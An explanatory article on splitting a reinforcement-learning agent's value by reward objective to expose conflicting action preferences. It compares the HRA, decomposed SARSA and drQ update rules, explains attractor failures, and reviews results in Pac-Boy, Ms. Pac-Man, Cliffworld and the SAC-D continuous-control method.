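# Splitting a reinforcement-learning policy's value by objective to find conflicting action preferences

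## What a single value hides

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Designers usually want an agent to meet several objectives. A driving agent, for example, should make progress, avoid crashes and save fuel, so its designer writes a reward for each objective and adds the rewards together. From this total reward, the agent learns a single value for each available action, an estimate of all the reward still to come, and it takes the action with the highest value. That value does not show whether every objective favoured the action or whether some favoured a different one. Splitting the value into one part per objective can show this.

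### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its situation (for a car, perhaps its speed, its lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead), and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and returns a reward, a single number that may be positive or negative. The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so two cars in the same state face the same prospects, however they got there.

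The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for acting. In each state s, it gives a probability to each available action a, or names one action. Training aims for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a crash penalty 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as it would now.

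The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Here r_0 is the reward for the first action, r_1 is the reward one step later, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The definition covers actions that the policy would never choose. For an agent that always slows down before a bend, the value of speeding is the value of speeding once and then driving as usual. Each value also depends on the policy, so changing the policy changes the values even if the road and the rewards stay the same. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q is called greedy.

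### Rewards that are sums

In many tasks the reward is defined as a sum. In Lunar Lander, a standard test task, the agent must land a small spacecraft on a pad. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists nine components in the task's reward. Four of them are a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, and separate penalties for using the main engine and the side engines. The other five are shaping rewards, which guide learning but aren't part of the task's true aim. They are based on the craft's angle, position and velocity and each leg's contact with the ground. The simulator computes all nine components separately but, by default, passes only their total to the agent.

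In symbols, the composite reward is

R(s, a) = Σ_c w_c R_c(s, a)

where c runs over the objectives, R_c is the reward component for objective c, and the weight w_c sets how much that component counts.

Once the reward components are summed, the learned value does little to explain why the agent acted as it did. In the slides for their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues imagine a developer trying to find that explanation in a trained Q-function. The function provides only a predicted value of 243.74839 for the chosen action and 239.25245 for the alternative. The difference of about 4.5 determines the choice without explaining it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The value of swerving does not show whether the car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.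 The paper also points to the video game Dota 2, where the reward given to learning agents sums more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

### Why the value splits exactly

The sum in the reward carries over to the value. Let the component value Q_c(s, a) be the expected discounted future reward from component c alone, when the agent takes a in s and then follows the same policy π as before. Start from the definition of the composite value and put in the weighted sum:

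Q(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_c w_c R_c(s_t, a_t) ]

The number of components is finite and the weights are constants, so the two sums can change places and the weights can move forward:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ_c w_c Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t, a_t) ]

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, a rule known as linearity of expectation. Applying it gives

Q(s, a) = Σ_c w_c E[ Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_c w_c Q_c(s, a)

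The proof needs few assumptions. Linearity of expectation holds even when the terms are dependent, as objectives usually are (a crash also ends progress). The policy doesn't have to be good. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) derives the same identity for an agent that picks its actions at random. Each component can depend on the state in any way, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of the components. A reward that multiplied progress by a safety factor would not split this way.

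Every component value must describe the same policy. Suppose a road forks, with a reward of 10 for one objective on the left branch, a reward of 10 for another objective on the right, and no way back. At the fork, an agent that pursued only the first objective would expect 10, and so would an agent that pursued only the second. These values add up to 20, but no single agent can collect more than 10. Van Seijen and colleagues use such separately optimal values in their system and note that the sum generally differs from the true optimal value. The learning rule therefore has to tie every component value to the one policy the agent follows.

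The component values don't include the weights, so a designer can change the weights and recompute the total without learning new predictions. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the new total is still the value of the old policy, and that an agent retrained under the new weights might behave quite differently.

### Two states with the same totals

An invented example shows what the total value leaves out. A driving agent has two objectives, progress and safety, each with weight 1, and chooses between slowing down and speeding up. The road ahead is open in state A and has a queue of stationary cars in state B.

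| State | Action | Progress value | Safety value | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open road | Slow | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| A, open road | Speed | 9 | −6.5 | 2.5 |
| B, queue ahead | Slow | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| B, queue ahead | Speed | 3.7 | −1.2 | 2.5 |

If a crash has a reward of −100 and discounting is ignored, a safety value of −6.5 means a 6.5 percent chance of crashing, and −1 means a 1 percent chance. On the open road, speeding more than doubles the expected progress but makes a crash more than six times as likely. Behind the queue, a speeding car reaches the last vehicle a little sooner and has to brake hard, which leaves both progress and safety slightly worse.

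In both states, the composite value is 3 for slowing down and 2.5 for the other action, so a greedy policy slows down in both. In state A, the 0.5 margin comes from two large, opposing differences that nearly cancel: slowing down loses 5 points of progress and gains 5.5 points of safety. In state B, slowing down is better on both objectives, and the same margin is the sum of a 0.3 gain in progress and a 0.2 gain in safety.

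This affects how much anyone should rely on the choice. If the weight on safety drops from 1 to 0.9, slowing in state A is worth 3.1 and speeding 3.15, so the preference flips. In state B, no positive weights would make speeding better, because slowing is better on each objective. Errors in the estimates can also flip the preference in state A. If the agent's safety value for speeding there were 10% off, at −5.85 instead of −6.5, the agent would speed.

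State A contains an action conflict, meaning that one objective's weighted component value is higher for action a than for action b, while another objective's is higher for b. In state B, progress is positive and safety is negative for both actions, but there is no conflict because both values are higher for slowing. A conflict depends only on how each objective's component values order the actions, so an objective whose value is the same for every action can't contribute to one, however large that value is.

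When an agent has more than two actions available in a state, its objectives can conflict over one pair and agree on another. For example, a car may face a real trade-off between slowing down and speeding up, while every objective ranks swerving off the road last. It then makes more sense to compare the chosen action with one particular alternative by taking the difference in value for each objective. This is the idea behind the reward difference explanation.

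Whether a conflict shows up also depends on how finely the reward is divided. Juozapaitis and colleagues began with five components for Lunar Lander, one of which was the whole shaping reward, then split that one into four, for eight in all. MacGlashan and colleagues used nine for the same task because they counted the two legs separately. With a single shaping component, an action that improves the craft's angle but worsens its velocity gets one net value, which hides the conflict between the two, just as the composite value hid the one between progress and safety.

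### A conflict is not yet a mistake

Slowing is the correct choice in state A, given equal weights and accurate component values, even though the objectives conflict. The conflict doesn't mean something is wrong with the agent. Objectives that never conflicted would hardly need to be distinguished, and every car that brakes for a pedestrian gives up progress for safety.

Showing that the agent made a poor compromise, by giving up the wrong thing, requires evidence beyond the ranking alone. The weights may misstate what the designer wanted, one of the component values may be badly wrong, or the policy may fail to take the action with the highest composite value. A decision can also be bad when the component values agree. If the agent in state B could not detect a motorcyclist close behind, both component values could favour slowing and both could be mistaken. A designer can use an action conflict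 to find a state worth checking, where the outcome depends on how much one objective counts against another and a small error in either can change what the agent does.

### Other splits, and the turn to explanation

The term "value decomposition" has other uses in reinforcement learning. In research on cooperating agents, it means dividing the team's shared value among the agents, whereas a split by objective divides a single agent's value. A split over time divides the value by when the reward arrives. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes one such method, from 2024, in which the agent predicts each of its next n rewards.

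Splitting by objective began as a way to build agents and to train them faster. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) built a complex agent from simple subagents, each with its own reward. A central arbitrator chose the action with the highest total value across the subagents. In some cases, a subagent needed only a much smaller description of the world. Van Seijen and colleagues aimed to speed up learning. In a grid where fruit could appear in ten places, they gave each place its own reward component, because predictions about one fruit don't require information about the other nine. The agent learned markedly better than a standard one with the same network.

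In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues turned to explanation, using a very similar task. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, an agent gathered fruit on a grid where lightning could kill it. The composite values showed that the agent should move right, but not which fruit it was heading for or whether the danger of lightning had ruled out the other directions. The researchers therefore learned one component value for each fruit location and one for lightning. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the idea to Lunar Lander and criticized some of the earlier learning methods because their component values need not match the agent's later behavior. That mismatch is acceptable in a system built for speed, but an explanation based on those values would be wrong.

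The approach has since become the usual way to explain an agent's choice by the rewards it expects. In a survey of more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières counts ten that give explanations of this kind, eight of which split the reward by type. Work in this area continues with *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses a language model to do the splitting. The model receives the code of a reward function and has to return a version that lists the components separately, with a short name for each objective.

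## Learning component values that describe the actual policy

An agent can't calculate its component values straight from their definition, which averages over every possible future. It starts with guesses and corrects them from experience. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c for each objective c, and arrives in state s'. For each objective, it adds the reward it has just received to its current estimate of what will follow:

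target for Q_c(s, a) = r_c + γ Q_c(s', a')

It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this target, where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Building one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

The agent has observed the rewards and the next state, but the formula also needs a next action, a'. The choice of a' determines which policy the component values describe. They describe the agent's own policy only if every objective's update uses the same a', chosen the way the agent actually chooses its actions.

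### Three ways to choose the next action

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning rules that differ only in a'. With every weight set to 1, they are:

| Rule | Next action a' in the update for objective c | Policy that the component values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The action with the highest Q_c(s', a) | A separate policy for each objective, optimal for that objective alone |
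| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent takes next, including exploratory ones | The policy the agent follows in training |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s', a) | The greedy policy |

Van Seijen and colleagues developed HRA. Decomposed SARSA comes from Russell and Zimdars and builds on SARSA, a standard learning rule named for the data it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). The drQ update derives from *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning* (Kok and Vlassis, 2004), which presents it for teams of cooperating agents. Each agent updates its own share of the value using the joint action that is best for the whole team. Juozapaitis and colleagues replaced the agents with objectives.

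The rules can diverge widely in a single step. In the open-road state from the driving example, slowing had a progress value of 4 and a safety value of −1, while speeding had 9 and −6.5. If a car has just arrived in that state and we ignore the discount, HRA passes back 9 for progress, which assumes speeding, and −1 for safety, which assumes slowing. These add up to 8, although no action in that state has a total value above 3. drQ first finds the action with the best sum, which is slowing, and passes back its values of 4 and −1, for a total of 3.

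Decomposed SARSA passes back the values of whichever action the car takes. If the car explores by choosing at random 10 percent of the time, it speeds on 5 percent of its visits. SARSA then passes back an average of 4.25 for progress and −1.275 for safety, a total of 2.975.

### What each rule converges to

Under HRA, each component runs ordinary Q-learning on its own reward, always bootstrapping on the highest-valued next action. It converges to the return an agent could collect if no other objective mattered. That return is well defined, but it doesn't predict how much of the component's reward the agent using HRA will actually collect.

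Decomposed SARSA converges to the correct component values of the policy the agent follows in training. Russell and Zimdars showed that this leads to a globally optimal policy, whereas separate Q-learning for each component does not. But agents usually explore by taking some random actions while they learn and none afterwards, so the learned values are for a policy that makes more mistakes than the one being explained. For example, a grid agent that walks along a cliff edge and picks one of four moves at random 10 percent of the time has a 2.5 percent chance of stepping off the edge per move, or about 22 percent over ten moves. The learned safety value includes those falls, even though the greedy policy used after training never falls.

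Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less doesn't solve this. An explanation compares the chosen action with the alternatives, and the agent has to keep trying the alternatives to learn their values.

A variant called expected SARSA averages the values of the possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the value of the action taken. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines it with Russell and Zimdars' split and takes those probabilities from the composite value, so that all the components are learned for the same policy.

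A SARSA-type update is the natural choice for describing actual behaviour. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of a footballer's action into tactical features and bootstraps on the next action in the match data, so the values reflect how the recorded teams continued rather than how an ideal player would have.

drQ aims at the greedy policy directly. Its total is easy to analyse. Let a⁺ be the action with the highest composite value in s'. Multiply each component's update by its weight and add them up:

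Σ_c w_c Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Σ_c w_c Q_c(s, a) + α [ Σ_c w_c r_c + γ Σ_c w_c Q_c(s', a⁺) ]

The sum on the left is the composite value, and the rewards add up to the composite reward. Because a⁺ maximizes the composite value, the last sum equals max_a' Q(s', a'). The line is therefore ordinary Q-learning on the composite reward. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove this equivalence for the case where every component's learner observes the full state. The convergence proofs for Q-learning then apply to the composite value.

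Those proofs don't cover the components. They rely on contraction, which means that an update, on average, shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Components can violate this when the best action changes. In the open-road state, a⁺ switches to speeding if the safety estimate for speeding improves by 10 percent, to −5.85. The total that drQ passes back rises only from 3 to 3.15, but its progress part jumps from 4 to 9 and its safety part falls from −1 to −5.85.

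Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) encountered the same problem in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, where their system predicts the joint distribution of all the components' returns. They prove contraction for the whole distribution when the policy is fixed, but only for the expected total return when updates use the best action for the sum.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's component values converge when they are stored in a table. For every objective, state and action, Q_c converges with probability 1 to the value of that objective under the optimal policy. The component updates may not contract at first, but they do after a finite number of steps. Intuitively, once the composite estimates are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing, and from then on drQ is evaluating one fixed policy.

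The convergence conditions are the same as for ordinary Q-learning. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often. The learning rates for each pair must add up to infinity, so that the estimates can move as far as needed from their starting values. The squares of those rates must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of noise dies out. Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

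When two actions tie exactly, the correct split can depend on how the agent breaks the tie. At the fork where each branch offers 10 points for a different objective, both branches are optimal, but the component values are 10 and 0 for one branch and 0 and 10 for the other.

For tasks with too many states for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues built a deep version, drDQN, on the standard deep Q-network (DQN). Each component has a neural network with parameters θ_c, and the networks can share their first layers. The agent stores its experiences in a memory and trains on random batches from it. For each stored step, training reduces the squared difference between Q_c(s, a; θ_c) and the target

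y_c = r_c + γ Q_c(s', a⁺; θ'_c)

or just r_c if the episode has ended. The parameters θ'_c are an older copy that the agent refreshes periodically, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. The same older copies, summed over all components, determine a⁺. The convergence theorem doesn't extend to these networks. Finding a⁺ also requires a short list of actions to search. For continuous actions such as steering angles, MacGlashan and colleagues take the next action from a separate policy network.

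Both the rule and its target remain in use. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of methods for radio systems, describes drQ in explaining how reward decomposition yields explanations. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that chooses the next action in the same way but splits rewards for a purely numerical reason. It learns values on a logarithmic scale, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so it keeps positive and negative rewards apart. Both parts bootstrap on the action that is best for the actual total.

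### Why separate maxima overestimate

Once HRA has converged, each component satisfies

Q_c(s, a) = E[ r_c + γ max_a' Q_c(s', a') ]

and the weighted sum of the components is

Q_HRA(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σ_c w_c max_a' Q_c(s', a') ]

where r is the composite reward. For an agent that takes one action at a time, the maximum should be outside the sum. Moving it inside can only raise the result, as long as the weights are positive:

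Σ_c w_c max_a' Q_c(s', a') ≥ max_a' Σ_c w_c Q_c(s', a')

The left side uses each component's own best action, while the right side uses a single action for all of them. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every component. In the open-road state, the left side is 8 and the right side is 3. Behind the queue of cars, slowing is best for both objectives, so the two sides are equal. The error therefore arises in states where the objectives have different best actions, which are the states where an explanation by objective would be most useful.

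The error also spreads to earlier states, because the inflated value of s' becomes part of the target for every state that leads to s'. It shrinks only by a factor of γ per step. If γ is 0.99 and the agent is certain to reach s', an error of 5 points at s' is still about 3 points fifty steps earlier.

No policy gets a higher return on objective c than the policy that is optimal for c alone, so each HRA component is at least as high as the same component under the best overall policy. The weighted sum of the HRA components is therefore never lower than the optimal composite value.

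This error can distort the agent's choices because it does not raise the values of all actions equally. HRA counts every goal within reach in full, so it overestimates the value of actions that keep several goals within reach, but not of actions that leave only one.

### An agent that waits forever

Laroche and colleagues show the consequence in a very small task. An agent has three actions: take goal 1, take goal 2, or wait. Taking either goal ends the episode, and waiting leaves the agent where it was, with no reward. Let each goal be worth 1 and the discount factor be 0.9. HRA learns these values:

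| Action | Value for goal 1 | Value for goal 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each 0.9 is correct for an agent that cares only about that goal, since it could wait once and take the goal on the next step. But an agent with both goals can't take both on the next step, so waiting is worth 0.9 at most. The two values add up to 1.8, which is more than 1, so the agent waits. It is then in the same state with the same values, so it waits again and never collects anything. Under drQ, both components bootstrap on the same goal. If ties go to goal 1, waiting is worth 0.9 for goal 1 and nothing for goal 2, so the agent acts at once.

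Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. The comparison is partly misleading, because the two goals don't have to be equal. If goal 2 were worth only 0.8, waiting would still score 1.62, against 1 for going to goal 1. With rewards r_1 and r_2, the agent waits whenever γ is greater than both r_1/(r_1 + r_2) and r_2/(r_1 + r_2). Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because the values aren't tied.

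Attractors arise in ordinary navigation too. In another example from the paper, an agent stands beside a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away and worth 1. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. Bumping into the wall leaves it in place, and HRA values that action at 3γ². It values moving towards a fruit at γ + 2γ³. With γ = 0.9, these values are 2.43 and about 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall repeatedly. With γ = 0.4, they are 0.48 and about 0.53, so the agent goes for a fruit. The preferred action changes at γ = 0.5.

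An agent can get stuck even while it keeps moving. The first version of the paper describes a player in a two-by-two block of cells surrounded by eight fruits. With γ = 0.9, Laroche and colleagues' formulas give a value of about 6.50 to moving to another cell of the block and 6.21 to eating one of the two fruits next to the player. The four cells are equivalent by symmetry, so the player keeps moving inside the block without eating.

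Lowering the discount factor γ removes attractors but also makes distant rewards count for less. The researchers prove that a deterministic task with no negative rewards, in which the agent can undo every move, has no attractors if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions the limit is 1/3, at which a reward four steps ahead counts for about 1 percent of its value. Attractors are also impossible if no action is ever worse for any objective than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems, in which each objective is the progress of one job, meet this condition. Navigation doesn't, because moving towards one place often means moving away from another.

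### Three update rules in Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested these predictions in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions while two ghosts wander at random. At the start of a game, each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. The player gains 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. A game ends when the last fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for a table, but its reward splits into one component per fruit position and one per ghost. The learner for a fruit tracks only the player's 76 possible positions, and the learner for a ghost tracks the 76² combinations of player and ghost positions.

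They compared three bootstrapping rules. Egocentric learners bootstrap on their own best action, as in HRA. Agnostic learners treat all next actions as equally likely, so they evaluate a player that moves at random. Empathic learners bootstrap on the action with the highest summed value, as in drQ. Training lasted 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round.

| Method | Discount factor | Average score |
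|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | About −80 |
| Q-learning with one linear value function | – | Lowest of the trained agents |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Barely above linear Q-learning |
| Deep Q-networks | – | Stalls close to 20 |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Above the deep networks, but rarely eats every fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near the maximum |
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near the maximum |
| Expected maximum | – | 37.5 |

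As the theory predicts, the egocentric agent with γ = 0.9 went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, which it then avoided perfectly. With γ = 0.4, the egocentric agent matched the empathic one, learned slightly faster and tended to finish its games about 20 turns sooner. Heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so the agent lost little by ignoring distant fruit.

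That success depended on noise-free rewards. When the researchers added random noise to every learner's reward at every step, the empathic agent with γ = 0.9 did better than the egocentric agent with γ = 0.4, even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance. This is unsurprising because at γ = 0.4, a fruit whose reward is five steps ahead has a value of about 0.01, the same size as the smallest noise they used.

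The empathic agent did not meet the conditions for guaranteed convergence. The action with the best sum depends on all the fruits and ghosts, so a learner that observes only one fruit and the player can't determine that action and can only estimate it. Laroche and colleagues never saw training fail to converge, but the ghost learners became too cautious because they couldn't predict the player's next move, and the agent struggled to eat the last fruits. Limiting what each learner observes speeds up learning, but component values meant as explanations need learners that observe everything the agent's choice depends on.

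In the first version of the paper, the researchers also combined egocentric learners for the ghosts with empathic learners for the fruits. This mix performed very well, even with a high discount factor, because ghosts only repel the player and so don't create attractors. It is a sensible way to build a player, but an explanation based on it would combine a fruit value for one policy with a ghost value for another.

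### Learning speed and Ms. Pac-Man

Van Seijen and colleagues accepted HRA's inexact total in exchange for faster learning. The optimal value function of a game with many objects is complicated, so a network learns it slowly. They proposed training the network on a simpler function that still leads to good actions.

Laroche and colleagues isolated this effect on a five-by-five grid with five fruits. They trained a network on the exact values of 1,000 random states, so it did not have to find a policy, and measured how well an agent played when it moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest predicted value. After training on so few examples, the agent played better with the egocentric values than with the optimal ones, even though the optimal values lead to clearly better play in theory, because the network learned the egocentric values much more accurately. Splitting the target by fruit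 made training faster still. Performance dropped sharply as γ approached 1, where attractors appear.

HRA's best-known result is its score in the full game of Ms. Pac-Man:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning system | 6,673 | 2,251 |

Van Seijen and colleagues trained HRA on about 150 million frames of the game, compared with 800 million for A3C, a standard deep learning method. A3C's best score from the fixed start was 2,423. HRA learned close to 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one location on a map. Each function covers around a thousand states, while the whole game has about 10⁷⁷. In another experiment, the system also memorized sequences of moves that had completed a level, and it reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. That version relied on every game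 starting the same way.

The result is strong evidence that splitting a task can make it easier to learn, but it doesn't support bootstrapping on each component's own best action, because the Ms. Pac-Man agent's value functions described a player that moves at random. Laroche and colleagues call this target agnostic. It also gave HRA its best results in the fruit-gathering task. Because all the components evaluate the same random policy, their values add up correctly and create no attractors.

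The component values still describe a player that moves at random rather than the agent's actual policy. A random player near a ghost is likely to run into it, so the ghost components exaggerate the danger to a player that steers away. When only a few pellets remained, these penalties outweighed the points and the agent had trouble finishing levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the point-scoring components before adding the ghost values. This improved play, but the values used to choose actions were no longer a plain sum of expected rewards.

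A later comparison suggests that own-best-action learning has no lasting advantage in scores. Zhang and colleagues split the rewards of six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, by source. Their system, which bootstraps on the best action for the summed reward, matched or beat HRA in all six. But it also learned distributions of returns, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of next action alone. In several games, it did no better than a similar system that didn't split the reward.

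### Checking the values in Cliffworld

An agent can score well with inaccurate component values, as long as they rank its actions well. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore tested the values themselves in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. Its cells can contain a cliff (−10 points), gold bars (10), a monster, which also carries a penalty, or one of two treasures (1 and 15). Reaching a cliff, monster or treasure ends the episode, but collecting gold doesn't. The best route goes around a line of cliffs to the larger treasure and avoids the monster. Each component had a linear network with one input per cell, which amounts to a table.

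At intervals during training, the researchers used the known rules of the grid to calculate the exact component values of each agent's current greedy policy. They then measured the average absolute difference between these values and the ones the agent had learned. This test is fair even for an agent that plays badly, because it compares the agent's predictions with the results of its own policy.

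The difference fell to nearly zero for drDQN and the deep version of decomposed SARSA, and both agents learned the best route. HRA's difference remained large, and its agent failed to learn the route.

The component values showed why HRA failed. In the cell directly below the treasure, the correct move is up. HRA's agent instead moved right into the wall, repeatedly, until the episode ended. Its treasure values were similar to those of the other agents, but it also predicted a gold reward for each of the three moves that didn't end the episode. The gold component's values were based on the agent going for the gold in the cliffs after hitting the wall, and the treasure component's values were based on it taking the treasure, but the agent did neither.

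The same attractor problem appears here, with treasure and gold as the two goals. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, delaying a treasure worth 15 by one step reduces its value by only 0.15 points. Any gold value above 0.15 makes the wall more attractive than the treasure, and 10 points of gold are still worth about 8 from twenty steps away.

An explanation built from these values would correctly identify the gold value as the reason for the move, but it would also lead readers to expect gold that the agent never collects. That would mislead a user who wants to know what the agent will do next. Knowing which value decided the move is still useful to a developer looking for a fault, and Juozapaitis and colleagues used it that way.

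The Cliffworld results give a clear reason to reject HRA's values as explanations, but they don't favor drQ over decomposed SARSA. Both methods came close to the exact values with 10 percent random moves late in training, although Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that exploration distorts SARSA's values. Both also learned to land consistently in Lunar Lander, while HRA's policy kept getting worse. The reasons to prefer drQ to SARSA are therefore the convergence theorem and the argument behind the cliff-edge example, and they matter most in tasks where one random move can bring a very large penalty.

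## Component critics for continuous control

drQ picks its next action by comparing the total value of every action on a short list. A car's throttle has no such list, because it can take any position between closed and fully open. Dividing each control into a few levels works only for simple machines. A simulated humanoid often used in robotics research has 17 joint torques to set at every step, and three levels for each would already give 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations.

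Actor-critic methods avoid this search by training two networks. The actor is the policy, which maps a state to an action or a probability distribution over actions. The critic takes a state and an action as input and estimates Q(s, a). This estimate changes smoothly with the action, so its slope shows which small change to the throttle would raise the predicted value, and training adjusts the actor in that direction. The critic is trained on the usual target, r + γ Q(s', a'), where a' is an action drawn from the actor.

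An actor makes it easy to have all the component values describe the same policy, because every component bootstraps on the single a' that the actor supplies. As with SARSA, however, the values include the effects of any randomness in the agent's actions during training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested their trained agents without this randomness, so their component values describe a slightly noisier policy than the one they tested.

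### Three changes to an existing algorithm

MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe for splitting the critic of almost any actor-critic method:

1. Give the critic m outputs instead of one, where m is the number of reward components.
2. Update each output with the method's usual rule, but use that component's reward in place of the composite reward.
3. To improve the actor, first add up the weighted outputs to get the composite value, then proceed as usual.

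Component critics work with methods that follow the critic's gradient and with methods that compute a better action distribution and then fit the actor to it. In theory, the actor's training doesn't change, because the weighted sum of the components equals the single value it replaces. In practice, the critic is harder to train because one network has to make m predictions, and errors in any of them affect the actor.

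### SAC-D, step by step

The researchers applied the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes in detail. Unlike a plain actor-critic method, SAC gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps the actor from settling on one behaviour too early. The bonus for an action is −α log π(a|s), where the coefficient α sets its size. The bonus is larger for less probable actions, and its average is proportional to the policy's entropy, or randomness.

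SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. An actor trained to maximize predicted value will choose actions that a critic overrates, and a second critic is unlikely to overrate the same ones. Each critic has a slowly changing copy, called a target network, which is used to compute the critics' training targets.

The split version is called SAC-D. Each update has the following steps, with k for one of the two critics, θ_k for its parameters and θ'_k for those of its target network:

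1. Draw a batch of stored steps (s, a, r, s'), where r is now a list of m rewards.
2. Sample two actions from the current actor: a' in state s', for the critics' targets, and u in state s, for the actor's update.
3. Add the entropy bonus to the list as one more reward component, r_(m+1) = −γ α log π(a'|s').
4. For each target network, compute the composite value Σ_c w_c Q_c(s', a'; θ'_k), and select the network with the lower one.
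5. Set the target for every component to y_c = r_c + γ Q_c(s', a'; θ'_k), using the selected network throughout.
6. For both critics, compute the squared difference between each Q_c(s, a; θ_k) and y_c.
7. Compute the actor's loss, α log π(u|s) − min_k Σ_c w_c Q_c(s, u; θ_k).
8. Update the critics, either with the average of the component gradients or with a method called CAGrad.
9. Update the actor, then move each target network a small fraction of the way (0.5 percent in the experiments) towards its critic.

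SAC's actor maximizes future reward plus future entropy, so the designer's objectives alone don't add up to the value that guides it. A separate entropy component helps explain the actor's choices by showing how much of a preference comes from the bonus for randomness. The public SAC-D code from Sony (2022), where the method originated, automatically adds this component to those the user specifies.

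### A missing minus sign

In the printed algorithm, the entropy component is γ α log π(a'|s'), without the minus sign shown in step 3. The standard SAC target is

y = r + γ [ min_k Q(s', a'; θ'_k) − α log π(a'|s') ]

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Vision-based Robotics* (2022) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) both subtract the logarithm, as do MacGlashan and colleagues in their own description of SAC. With every weight set to 1, the SAC-D targets add up to

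Σ_c r_c + r_(m+1) + γ Σ_c Q_c(s', a'; θ'_k)

where the first sum covers the designer's m components and the second also includes entropy. This matches the SAC target only if r_(m+1) equals −γ α log π(a'|s').

The sign has a large effect. If α is 0.2, γ is 0.99 and log π(a'|s') is −3, the correct component is a bonus of about 0.59, while the printed one is a penalty of the same size. The critics would then penalize future randomness while the correctly signed actor loss rewarded present randomness. Since the SAC-D agents performed about as well as SAC agents, this is probably a misprint and not a fault in the experiments. MacGlashan and colleagues repeat it in the conference version, so anyone implementing SAC-D from the printed algorithm needs to restore the minus sign.

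### Taking every prediction from one critic

A literal reading of the recipe would apply SAC's minimum to each component separately. Suppose the two target networks make these predictions for the same action:

| | Progress | Safety | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Second network | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Separate minimums | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| SAC-D | 10 | −6 | 4 |

Taking the minimum separately for each component combines the second network's low estimate of progress with the first network's low estimate of safety. The total of 2 is lower than either network's composite value. SAC-D instead takes both estimates from the network with the lower composite value, here the first, so its total matches that of ordinary SAC.

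Taking a separate minimum for each component makes the total too low, just as the separate maximums in HRA make it too high. The underestimation grows with the number of components. If the networks' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large for every component, it is proportional to the number of components with separate minimums, but only to the square root of that number with a single minimum. With nine components, separate minimums would therefore cause three times as much underestimation as a single minimum.

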